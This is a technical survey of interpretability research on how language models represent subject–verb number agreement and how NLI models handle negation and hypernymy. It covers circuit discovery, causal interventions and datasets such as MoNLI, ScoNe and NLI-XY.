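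Transfer declined as the grammatical distance between languages grew, for every construction and position tested. Boguraev and colleagues see this as evidence that the directions don't merely link translated words, since their sentences were close translations of one another. But they also found that languages with similar grammar tend to share more word pieces and more words of common origin. A direction tied to vocabulary could therefore produce the same decline, and their data were too limited to separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary. The correlation across 57 languages has the same problem.

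The directions also worked with continuations absent from training and between languages written in different scripts, which is the stronger evidence against the vocabulary explanation. This supports a partly shared representation of number, but the steps that produce it could still differ. A model might take number from the noun in English and partly from the article in Spanish, then store the result along the same direction.

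## How does number get from the subject to the verb?

In the models researchers have traced most closely, number travels in three steps. Components at the subject register whether it is plural, attention heads copy that information to the last word before the verb, and later components turn it into a preference for "are" or "is". Researchers disagree about how many components this takes.

Finlayson and colleagues ranked GPT-2's neurons by their effect on the verb, but a ranking does not show which component passes information to which. Later researchers therefore looked for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that account for a particular behaviour.

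### Testing a circuit

One way to test a circuit is to keep its components running and disable all the others. Researchers usually disable a component by fixing it at its average value over many sentences, because zero may be a value it never normally takes. They can also do the reverse, disabling the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score the two tests as follows, where m is the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb:

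faithfulness = (m with only the circuit running − m with everything disabled) / (m in the intact model − m with everything disabled)

completeness = (m with only the circuit disabled − m with everything disabled) / (m in the intact model − m with everything disabled)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use two related scores in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. Necessity is the share of the logit difference that disappears when they disable the circuit. Sufficiency is the usual activation patching score, with the circuit's values copied from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number.

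In the language model Pythia-1B, for example, the average logit difference was 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one. Disabling the identified circuit reduced the difference to 0.76, so necessity was 78%. Copying in the circuit's values from the other sentence changed it to −2.29. A complete reversal would be −3.48, so sufficiency was 83%. The rest of the model keeps running during this copying test and can contribute to the result, which it cannot do in the test of faithfulness.

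### Heads, features or neurons?

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for a circuit made only of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 of them. Africa measured each head's effect on the choice between forms such as "walks" and "walk", then added heads to the circuit one at a time, keeping those that improved its accuracy. Heads outside the circuit took their values from randomly chosen prompts.

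After a single name, such as "Alice", a circuit of 12 heads was right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the whole model. But every subject in this test was singular, so a circuit that always favoured "walks" would have passed. With subjects like "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads was right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 88% for the whole model. When Africa combined plural subjects with negation, irregular verbs and other complications, a circuit needed 125 heads to reach 80%, compared with 100% for the whole model.

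This is weak evidence about how GPT-2 handles number. Some of the complications, such as choosing "walked" over "walk", do not involve number, and adding heads one at a time can miss heads that help only in combination.

Heads and neurons can also be hard to interpret, because a single unit may have several unrelated functions. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron in an image classifier that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds circuits from features that people can interpret. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all zero, and learns to reconstruct the original vector from the nonzero values. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, such as "plural noun".

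According to Yao and colleagues, the agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had fewer than 250 components. The weakness of this approach is that autoencoder features never reconstruct the model's activations exactly, so a circuit made of these features cannot explain what the model does with the rest. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained their own autoencoders on Pythia-70M, and these generally captured 80% to 90% of the variation in its activations.

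Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can do just as well if researchers choose the right ones. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one position at a time. It expands the position's vector into a longer list of values, applies a nonlinear function to each value separately, and compresses the result into an output vector. Earlier work on circuits had treated the coordinates of the output vector as neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the values in the longer list.

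They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sentence structures, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to evaluate it. Circuits made of the middle values were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. This is likely because the nonlinear function acts on each middle value separately, which gives individual values some tendency to take on distinct roles during training. By contrast, a network could rotate its output vectors and adjust later weights to match without changing any prediction, so a property need not correspond to a single output coordinate. Mueller and colleagues counted coordinates of each layer's vector, which may partly explain why they needed thousands of neurons in GPT-2.

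Arora and colleagues chose neurons with a better method, relevance patching, and got nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 middle values. Relevance patching avoids a separate run for every neuron. It multiplies the difference in a neuron's value between the two sentences by a gradient, which estimates how much the logit difference changes per unit change in that value.

However, gradients can miss important components. Solinsky and Pakhomov used gradients to search one set of sentences for plural-noun features and found only one of three, although swapping the values of the other two also changed the verb. Gradients are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but researchers still have to test the shortlisted components by intervening on them.

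### The route, step by step

Yao and colleagues traced how number gets from the subject to the verb in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Using phrases such as "The key to the cabinet", they reduced the circuit to 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are at the subject and eight are at the last word before the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced a similar route through the features of Pythia-70M, which has six layers.

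The ten subject neurons detect plural nouns. Their average values are between 1.0 and 3.6 for plural nouns and close to zero for singular nouns and non-nouns. Yao and colleagues left the MLP in layer 0 out of the circuit because disabling it at the subject damaged the model's predictions in general. They suggest that layer 0 determines the subject's number and that the ten neurons, in layers 1 to 12, strengthen this signal and pass it on.

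Pythia-70M also seems to represent singular as the absence of plural. Its word embeddings contain several plural features, which partly divide nouns by meaning. One responds most to people and organisations ("men", "companies"), another to objects ("lamps", "tables"), and a third to words connected with art, learning and religion.

Solinsky and Pakhomov checked only the embeddings in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. There too, nearly all the number features marked plurals. In Gemma, as in Pythia, removing the main plural feature from a plural noun usually changed the verb preference more than adding it to a singular noun. In Llama, adding it had the larger effect, so the evidence that singular is the default is weaker there.

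In Pythia-1B, head 7 of layer 13 moves most of the number information from the subject to the verb, with a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. The next most important head scores 14% on the lower of the two measures. Number occupies a single direction in the head 7 output, which has 256 dimensions. Swapping only that direction had a sufficiency of 71%, while swapping everything else in the output slightly strengthened the original verb preference.

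The head gets information directly from the subject and, by the end of training, about half as much from the preposition that follows, which must have received the subject's number in an earlier layer. Pythia-70M similarly has both a direct route and an indirect one through the word after the subject.

The indirect route also explains one kind of agreement error. After "The lawyers that the minister", the verb should be singular, to match "minister". But Solinsky and Pakhomov found that a plural subject places a plural-verb feature on every word of the relative clause that follows it, including "minister", the word from which Pythia-70M predicts the clause's verb. Removing the feature there greatly reduced the bias towards the wrong verb. Finlayson and colleagues had seen the same bias in GPT-2.

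It is still unclear how the model identifies which noun is the subject. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one. Solinsky and Pakhomov used an autoencoder to search an important head's query vector for a feature that directs the head's attention to the subject. Removing a single feature weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half in 11.0% of cases, but removing a random direction did so in 11.6%, so the autoencoder had found nothing specific to subjects.

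The last eight neurons in Pythia-1B's circuit are in layers 14 and 15. One is active after plural subjects and raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have", and two others are active after singular subjects and favour singular verbs. The other five reduce the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms, which rose by 25% when Yao and colleagues disabled all five. In Pythia-70M, plural nouns affect the verb mainly by suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs.

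### A single direction near the output

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examined six models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. In each, a single direction at the last word before the verb was enough to control agreement.

Schiffman's method looks for directions along which the activations vary and to which the verb preference is sensitive. It stacks the activations from many prompts in a matrix H, after subtracting their average, and the gradients of the verb preference in a matrix J. The singular value decomposition of HJᵀ then ranks directions by the two properties combined. In all six models the top direction far outweighed the next. To reverse number, Schiffman reflects an activation h along this direction:

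h̃ = h − 2[(h − μ) · q]q,

where q is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average activation. This resembles Hao and Linzen's reversal of number in BERT with α = 2, but uses only one direction.

After "The key next to the cabinets", the reflection cut one model's probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised its probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. To measure the effect across 600 test prompts, Schiffman calculated how often a plural prompt favours plural verbs more than a singular prompt does. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. The intact models scored 0.81 to 0.93. Reflection lowered the scores to 0.02 to 0.09, while keeping only the one direction raised them to 0.92 to 1.00.

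With the direction removed, the models usually favoured the wrong verb. They scored 0.10 to 0.24, whereas erasing number alone should give about 0.5. This may be partly because each prompt contained a second noun of the opposite number. A model that had lost the subject's number but still responded to the other noun would score below chance. This would also explain why the models did better when they kept only that direction than when they were intact.

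The direction appears late in every model, from layer 28 of 32 in Llama to the last layer in GPT-2 Large and Gemma, so it captures only the last part of how number gets from the subject to the verb. In GPT-2 Large, Schiffman used the final vector, from which the model calculates each verb's score as a weighted sum. The method can find only one direction there, but the top direction was also dominant one layer earlier.

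Schiffman defined the direction using only "is", "are", "was" and "were", but reversing it while the models wrote longer texts also affected other verbs. Llama wrote "artificial intelligence have" and "we has", and GPT-2 Medium wrote "all men is created equal". The direction therefore seems to carry number in general rather than a preference between particular words.

The rest of the text also changed, and its topic shifted from solving medical problems in Llama's original continuation to improving people's lives in the altered one. Some drift is inevitable because each new word depends on the ones before it. Schiffman limited the side effects by intervening only when one of the four original verbs was likely to come next, and only enough to reverse the preference. The sample texts show that number can be reversed in fairly fluent writing, but not how much an unrestricted intervention would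 disturb other words.

### How the circuit forms during training

Researchers can follow a circuit's development in the Pythia models because copies are available from many points in training. Yao and colleagues studied Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M, each trained from a different random seed.

At training step 512 of 143,000, the models gave singular verbs a higher probability than plural ones, whatever the subject. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B chose the correct verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. Accuracy then changed little, ending at 94.8% for Pythia-1B and a median of 91.7% for the smaller models.

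But the circuit kept changing. The researchers counted how many of the highest-ranked subject neurons were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, the number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then ended at 31. In eight of the smaller models, it fell from 345–766 to 6–58. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, after which their circuits grew again, and one ended with 255 neurons.

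In Pythia-1B, two attention heads in layer 15 carried most of the number information early in training, but by step 18,000 head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the same neurons remained important but began to work through the new head. The most important head also changed in six of the ten smaller models. A model can therefore replace much of its mechanism for agreement while its test scores stay almost the same. Yao and colleagues do not know why the circuits shrink, but they speculate that the early, diffuse circuit serves as scaffolding for a more specialised one.

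### Does the circuit work in other sentences?

Yao and colleagues found the final circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it on other structures.

| Structure | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject's action | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
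| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No intervening words | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit carries over well to relative clauses. Values copied from sentences with relative clauses controlled the verb in sentences with prepositional phrases, with a sufficiency of 95% or more. But the nouns inside the relative clauses were always singular, so the researchers did not test the circuit on sentences such as "The guard that the doctors liked", where a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb.

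Adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", halved the circuit's sufficiency to 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last eight neurons may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. Their results count against this, because the circuit still works on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb.

The adverb result is also relevant to whether models have more than one mechanism for agreement, a question Finlayson and colleagues could not settle from their layer curves. Yao and colleagues intervened at both the subject and the last word, so the position of the neurons is a much less likely explanation for this result. In Pythia-1B, other components seem to contribute more to agreement after an adverb.

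### How compact is the mechanism?

The published sizes range from one direction to most of a model's attention heads.

| Study | Model | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | GPT-2 Small | Attention heads | 12 to 125 |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B | Autoencoder features | Under 250 |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | About 200 |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1B | MLP neurons and heads | 18 neurons, 1 head |
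| Schiffman | Six models, up to 32 billion parameters | Directions at the last word | 1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A single direction in Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 coordinates, and many neurons may contribute to it. Pythia-1B has both a one-dimensional channel in its main attention head and a larger set of neurons that write to and read from that channel, so the smallest figures in the table are compatible with each other.

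The circuit that researchers find also depends on how much of the verb preference they try to explain and which sentences they test. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for nearly all of the preference. Yao and colleagues accepted about 80% and left out layer 0, the preposition and a weaker attention head. They say that their circuit is not the complete mechanism. For long relative clauses, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a circuit too complex to draw, even in a model with only six layers.

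Some of the variation is real, however. Across the ten versions of Pythia-410M, the score of each version's leading head at the end of training (the lower of its necessity and sufficiency) ranged from 32% to 88%. These models have the same architecture, so whether one head dominates depends partly on chance differences between training runs.

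## Why are negation and hypernymy a harder test than agreement?

Subject–verb agreement is convenient for causal interventions because number belongs to a single noun and has two values, so researchers can swap it and know which verb form to expect. Negation and hypernymy are harder because whether one sentence entails another can depend on both the relation between two words and whether "not" applies to them. To predict what an intervention will do, researchers need a hypothesis about the steps a model takes to combine that relation with the negation. They also need a model that answers correctly, and early models largely ignored "not".

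Geiger and colleagues published their first interventions on negation in 2020, a year before Finlayson and colleagues published theirs on agreement in GPT-2, so research did not move neatly from grammar to logic. Both groups drew on earlier work, including Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 experiment, which corrected an LSTM's number information, and Vig and colleagues' gender-bias study.

### How "not" reverses entailment

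Anyone who dances also moves, so "dance" entails "move". Negation reverses the entailment, so "not move" entails "not dance". But "not dance" doesn't entail "not move", because someone who isn't dancing may still be moving.

The same thing happens with nouns. "Plants" is a hypernym (a more general word) of "flowers", and "flowers" is a hyponym (a more specific word) of "plants". In natural language inference, or NLI, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. If the two sentences differ only in these nouns, there are four cases:

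1. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because every flower is a plant.
2. "The children are holding plants" does not entail "The children are holding flowers". The plants could be ferns.
3. "The children are not holding flowers" does not entail "The children are not holding plants". Again, they could be holding ferns.
4. "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers".

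Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, treat the rest of the sentence, the context, as a function f that turns a noun into a sentence. If X ⊑ Y means that every X is a Y, and ⇒ means "entails", there are two main kinds of context:

Upward monotone: if X ⊑ Y, then f(X) ⇒ f(Y)

Downward monotone: if X ⊑ Y, then f(Y) ⇒ f(X)

The context and the word relation together determine the answer.

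| Context | Specific to general (flowers → plants) | General to specific (plants → flowers) | Unrelated (flowers → chairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward ("are holding …") | Entailment | No entailment | No entailment |
| Downward ("are not holding …") | No entailment | Entailment | No entailment |

This kind of reasoning, which works on ordinary sentences without first translating them into logical formulas, is called natural logic. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) traces it to work by van Benthem in the 1980s and Sánchez in 1991.

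Words other than "not" also create downward contexts, and a sentence can contain both downward and upward contexts. "Every child is holding a flower" entails "Every boy is holding a flower", so "child" is in a downward context. It also entails "Every child is holding a plant", so "flower" is in an upward context. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) mentions superlatives and the "if" part of conditional sentences as other downward contexts, and notes that semanticists still disagree about "only" and "many".

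### What changes for an intervention

"Athletes" is plural in any sentence, but whether "flowers" is the more general or the more specific word depends on the word it is paired with. It is more specific than "plants" and more general than "roses". A model therefore has to compare the two words before it can store how they are related.

The relation also has no fixed effect on the answer. Let r be 1 if the premise has the more specific noun and −1 if it has the more general one. Let m be 1 in an upward context and −1 in a downward one. The premise entails the hypothesis exactly when r × m = 1. If all four cases are equally common, knowing only r or only m doesn't help you guess the answer.

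Averaging effects across examples works for agreement but can fail here, because the same intervention can have opposite effects in different contexts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that changing the word relation r from −1 to 1 inside a model raises the log odds of "entailment" by 4 in upward contexts and lowers them by 4 in downward contexts. The average effect over equal numbers of upward and downward contexts is zero, even though the model uses the relation every time. Researchers therefore have to predict the result separately for each context, which requires a hypothesis about how the model combines r with the context's direction, m.

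The same structure can help researchers tell whether an activation stores an intermediate feature or the finished answer. In agreement, copying an activation from "The keys" into a run on "The key" should produce the plural verb whether the activation stores the subject's number or a finished choice of verb. In NLI, the two can give different results. Suppose the base input goes from "not holding plants" to "not holding flowers", and the source input goes from "saw a pug" to "saw a dog". The correct answer to both is "entailment". If the activation stores the word relation, copying it puts a specific-to-general relation under "not", and the base answer should change to "no entailment". If the activation stores the finished answer, the base answer should stay the same.

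### BERT's failure on negated sentences

Geiger and colleagues built the Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) dataset for such tests. They took sentences from SNLI, a standard NLI training set, and replaced one noun with a hypernym or hyponym from WordNet, a database of word relations. They used only replacements that appear in SNLI's training data, and removed unnatural sentences by hand. Each original sentence and its altered version gave two examples, one in each direction, only one of which is an entailment. MoNLI has 2,678 examples, and in 1,202 of them "not" applies to the replaced noun.

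A BERT model trained on SNLI scored 90.8% on SNLI's own test. On MoNLI, it scored 94.4% on examples without negation and 2.2% on examples with it. Guessing would give about 50%, so BERT was systematically wrong on the negated examples. If it had ignored "not" and judged the nouns as well as it did without negation, it would have scored about 5.6%. The three other models tested also scored below chance on negated examples, between 22.9% and 39.4%.

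Part of the difficulty comes from the training data. Only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences, so a model can do well on SNLI without learning how "not" affects entailment. But adding MNLI, a more varied training set with about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the results. Geiger and colleagues suggest that even these examples may not contain the right kind of inference.

They then fine-tuned the models on negated MoNLI examples. The replaced words in training, such as "food" and "instrument", differed from those in testing, such as "dog" and "building", so memorising the answer for each pair of words would not help. BERT reached 90.0% accuracy on the held-out words, while its SNLI score fell only to 90.5%. ESIM, an LSTM-based model, did better on the held-out words, at 96.2%, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%.

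BERT relied on what it had learned about words in pretraining. When it started from random weights and trained only on the negated examples, it reached 62.3%, compared with 96.7% when it started from its pretrained weights.

The test of new words was fairly narrow, since 152 of the 200 held-out examples concern dogs or buildings. All the fine-tuning examples contained "not", so a model could have scored well by reversing every word relation, even in sentences without negation. BERT's steady SNLI score makes that unlikely, because few SNLI examples involve negation and a model that always reversed the relation would have made many errors there.

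### When "not" does not apply to the noun

A sentence can contain "not" without reversing the relation between the nouns. *ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) expands each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated examples into a set of six, with up to two negations that may or may not apply to the replaced noun. The paper tests DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT already trained on three large NLI datasets, before and after further training on MoNLI. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. In each example, "racehorse" replaces "horse" in the second sentence.

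| Negations | Example | Before MoNLI | After MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The cowboy fell off a horse | 82.0 | 96.2 |
| One, not applying to the noun | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Two, neither applying | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | 81.5 | 99.5 |
| One, applying | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | 5.0 | 100.0 |
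| Two, one applying | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, both applying | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | 91.0 | 8.9 |

Before MoNLI training, DeBERTa failed exactly where ignoring negation gives the wrong answer. Afterwards it failed only where two negations cancel out.

A rule that reversed the relation whenever "not" appeared would fail on the second row, where DeBERTa scored 87.5%. The results instead fit a rule that reverses the relation if at least one negation applies to the noun. Both rules would score 100% on MoNLI, so a perfect score there cannot show which one a model follows.

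After further training on ScoNe's examples, DeBERTa scored 100% in all six conditions, but more than one algorithm could produce that score. She et al. describe two that always give the right answer. One records separately whether each of the two negations applies to the noun, and reverses the relation if exactly one does. The other counts the negations that apply and reverses the relation if the count is one.

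An intervention could distinguish an activation that records whether the first negation applies from one that stores the number of negations that apply. Suppose that only the first negation applies in the base input and only the second in the source input, and we copy the activation from the source run into the base run. If the activation records whether the first negation applies, the model should now answer as if no negation applied, so its answer should change. If the activation stores the count, which is one in both inputs, the answer should stay the same.

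The way researchers ask the question also affects how well a model seems to handle negation. She and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on the same six conditions. Its best overall score was 82%, while a model that ignored negation but made no other mistakes would score about 67%. When exactly one negation applied to the noun, no prompt got it above 69%. But when the researchers gave it short stories to finish, in which a sensible ending depended on a negation, it was right 92% of the time without any examples to follow. (More recently, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, found that two frontier models made no errors on their main test of following a specified interpretation of negation.)

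### Changing the sentence instead of the activations

Researchers can also change the sentences themselves to test whether a model responds to monotonicity and word relations. For this they need many sentences whose context and word relation they can vary separately. Rozanova and colleagues built such a dataset, NLI-XY, in 2021 by inserting pairs of nouns into contexts with a blank. Some of the sentences are odd, such as "I did not swim in a person", but the correct label always follows from the monotonicity of the context and the relation between the words.

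*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) uses NLI-XY to make four kinds of change.

| What changes | Before | After | Should the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pair and relation | There's a cat on the pc → machine | There's a cat on the tree → fruit tree | Yes |
| Word pair only | There are no students → first-year students yet | There are no people → women yet | No |
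| Context and monotonicity | You can't live without fruit → strawberries | All fruit → strawberries study English | Yes |
| Context only | He has no interest in seafood → oysters | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood → oysters | No |

For each kind of change, they measured how often the model gave a different label. They call a model sensitive if its label changes when it should, and robust if its label stays the same when it should. An ideal model would give a different label 100% of the time when the label should change and 0% of the time when it should not. The table shows these percentages for each model. RoBERTa and BART are larger relatives of BERT, and HELP is a training set that other researchers had designed to teach monotonicity.

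| Model and training data | Word pair: should change | Word pair: should not | Context: should change | Context: should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 35.0 | 34.1 | 46.8 | 41.2 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 36.1 | 33.2 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 61.3 | 34.3 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| RoBERTa, four NLI datasets | 68.2 | 29.4 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 | 82.8 | 16.3 |
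| BART, MNLI | 61.8 | 34.2 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| BART, MNLI and HELP | 76.6 | 26.8 | 79.1 | 18.9 |

Without HELP, RoBERTa and BART respond to the word pair but hardly at all to the context. RoBERTa changes its label slightly less often when a new context should reverse the answer than when it should not. It scores very well on robustness to context changes only because it ignores the context, just as a model that gave every example the same label would score perfectly.

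Accuracy on NLI-XY also suggests this. On its test set, a model that judged every word relation correctly but treated every context as upward would be right 60.2% of the time. Rozanova and colleagues (2021) reported 59.0% for RoBERTa and 60.6% for BART, and found that both routinely treated downward contexts as upward.

Training on HELP raised RoBERTa's sensitivity to contexts from 8.1% to 82.8%, and BART's from 13.0% to 79.1%. Adding more NLI data doesn't explain this, since the RoBERTa model trained on four standard datasets was still insensitive to context. HELP also improved the response to word pairs, although its purpose was to teach monotonicity. HELP had almost no effect on BERT, which is smaller.

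These changes do not match the probing results for the same models. In BART, a linear probe identified a context's monotonicity with 70% accuracy before HELP training and 73% after it, so monotonicity was about as easy to read before the model responded to it as afterward. In RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy for word relations fell from 84% to 76%, even though the model became more sensitive to them.

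The improvement came with lower accuracy on standard benchmarks. With the labels reduced to "entailment" and "non-entailment", RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 73.8% on SNLI and from 94.1% to 66.8% on MNLI. MNLI's three original labels are about equally common, so always answering "non-entailment" would score roughly 67%. BART's accuracy fell to 72.7% on SNLI and 80.2% on MNLI.

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that discouraging a model from using shortcuts may lower its benchmark scores. But a model can learn about negation without such a large drop, since the BERT model that Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned kept almost all of its SNLI accuracy. However, they tried different amounts of fine-tuning and chose the model with the best average on SNLI and MoNLI, and MoNLI covers a much narrower range of contexts than HELP.

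Sensitivity does not guarantee correct answers either. With only two labels, a model can change its answer whenever it should and still be wrong both times. BERT scored 2.2% on negated MoNLI examples, so swapping the two nouns would usually change its label from one wrong answer to the other. This would count as almost perfect sensitivity to word pairs.

The study does not change any activations, so it cannot show how a model arrives at its label. Rozanova and colleagues call the response to irrelevant changes a "direct causal effect", but they do not hold any component inside the model fixed, as a natural direct effect would require. They also note that the response to a relevant change combines every route from the sentence to the label. Replacing "You can't live without" with "All", for example, changes the words as well as the monotonicity. A model trained on HELP might change its label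 because it recognizes that the new context is downward, or because it has learned a separate response to each word such as "all" and "no".

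## Does BERT compute a word relation and reverse it under "not"?

In some experiments, BERT behaves as if it computes the relation between two words and reverses it under "not". When researchers copied activations between examples from MoNLI, whose sentence pairs differ in one noun, BERT's answers often changed as they would if it used this method. But a later study found that the activations that seemed to store the relation between the two nouns stored something about each noun separately. BERT may therefore compare the nouns later than the first results suggested, or in a different way.

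### The algorithm and one exchange

Geiger and colleagues wrote the hypothesised algorithm as a short program called INFER. It stores the relation between the two nouns, either "specific to general" or "general to specific", in a variable called lexrel. It then returns lexrel, or the reverse of lexrel if the sentences contain "not". An output of "specific to general" means the premise entails the hypothesis, and "general to specific" means it doesn't. INFER gets every MoNLI example right because it follows the rule that the researchers used to build the dataset.

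INFER is also a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that we can change partway through a run. If we replace the base input's lexrel with the source input's, INFER's answer should reverse when the two values differ and stay the same when they match. In an interchange intervention, we make the corresponding replacement inside BERT and check whether its answer matches INFER's.

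In the study's illustration, the base input has "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis, both under "not". The source input has "pugs" and "dogs".

| | Base input | Source input | Base input with the source's lexrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | trees → elms | pugs → dogs | trees → elms |
| Contains "not" | Yes | No | Yes |
| lexrel | General to specific | Specific to general | Specific to general |
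| Answer | Entailment | Entailment | No entailment |

To run this test on BERT, we first guess where BERT stores lexrel, for example in the layer 3 vector at the hypothesis noun. We then replace that vector at "elms" in the base run with the one at "dogs" from the source run, and check whether BERT answers "no entailment".

A single success is weak evidence, because the vector may record only the word "dogs". BERT would then compare "trees" with "dogs", which are unrelated, and would probably answer "no entailment" anyway. A more informative exchange uses "pugs → dogs" as the base and "elms → trees" as the source, both without "not". The relation is the same in both, so INFER predicts that the answer will stay "entailment". If the vector recorded only the word, BERT would compare "pugs" with "trees" and should change its answer.

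### Agreement on part of the data

Geiger and colleagues tested the BERT model they had fine-tuned on negated MoNLI examples. They considered three positions in each of its 12 layers, for a total of 36 candidate locations. The positions were the two nouns and a marker at the start of the input, whose final vector the classifier uses to choose a label.

Probes ruled out few of the 36 locations. They could decode the word relation, with high accuracy and selectivity, everywhere except the start marker in layers 1 and 2, which left 34 candidate locations for lexrel. They could decode the finished answer everywhere except the start marker in layers 1 to 4, which left 32 candidates for the answer.

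Interchange interventions are a more demanding test, but there are many to run. MoNLI has 2,678 examples, so testing every ordered pair takes about 7 million exchanges at one location and over 250 million at all 36. The researchers therefore tried a random sample of exchanges at each location, then ran all 7 million at the most promising location, the hypothesis noun in layer 3.

BERT did not match INFER on the whole dataset, so the researchers searched for subsets on which it did. They drew a graph with one point for each example and a line between two examples if BERT matched INFER when the examples exchanged vectors in either direction. In a consistent subset, a line connects every example to every other, which makes the subset a clique. For example, if lines connect A, B and C to one another but connect D only to A, then A, B and C form a consistent subset, and adding D would make it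 inconsistent.

A subset can be consistent even if the chosen vector has no effect on BERT's answers. Exchanging such a vector would never change an answer, and INFER also predicts no change when two examples have the same word relation. All the specific-to-general examples that BERT answers correctly, out of the 1,339 in MoNLI, would then form a consistent subset. To avoid this, the researchers first removed the examples with the fewest successful exchanges that changed BERT's answer, then removed the examples with the fewest lines until only a consistent subset remained.

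This procedure found four large, non-overlapping subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In the largest, BERT matched INFER on all 9,506 exchanges between different examples. Many exchanges in each subset changed BERT's answer.

To estimate how likely such subsets are by chance, Geiger and colleagues imagined a graph in which a coin flip decides whether to connect each pair. The expected number of consistent subsets of size k is

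C(2678, k) × 2^(−k(k − 1)/2),

where C(2678, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples and the other factor is the probability that lines connect all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. For k = 21 this is about 10⁻¹¹, and it shrinks extremely fast as k grows. A subset of 98 examples is therefore not the result of coin flips.

But BERT's answers could follow some other systematic rule. For example, the vector might store BERT's final answer instead of the word relation. In sentences without "not", the answer always matches the relation, so copying either would have the same effect. All 1,476 MoNLI examples without negation could then form one consistent subset, even though the vector didn't store the relation. The 1,202 examples with negation could form another, because their answer is always the reverse of the relation.

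Only a subset with both negated and unnegated examples can distinguish the two hypotheses. The search required each subset to contain both word relations, but not both negated and unnegated examples. A better comparison than coin flips would be to run the same search with a rival algorithm, such as one that copies the finished answer, and check whether it produces larger subsets.

### What "partially" means

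The title of the 2020 paper says the models "partially embed" a theory of word relations and negation. The four subsets contain 245 examples in total, about 9% of MoNLI. The largest covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (the more specific word in each pair). Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that the subset reflects a coherent area of meaning and is not a random sample.

They also point out that the results do not show that BERT departs from INFER everywhere else. They tested every pair at only one location, and BERT might store the relation in different places for different sentences. The relation might also occupy only part of a vector, so that copying the whole vector also copies unwanted information. Because their search removes one example at a time, it can miss larger subsets.

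Partial agreement could therefore mean that BERT uses INFER on only some sentences, that it uses INFER on all of them but the researchers looked in the wrong place for the rest, or that it uses another algorithm that happens to give the same results on these examples. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) extended the subset search to distinguish these cases. They keep only inputs the model answers correctly, look for large subsets in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent, and then examine what the inputs in each subset have in common.

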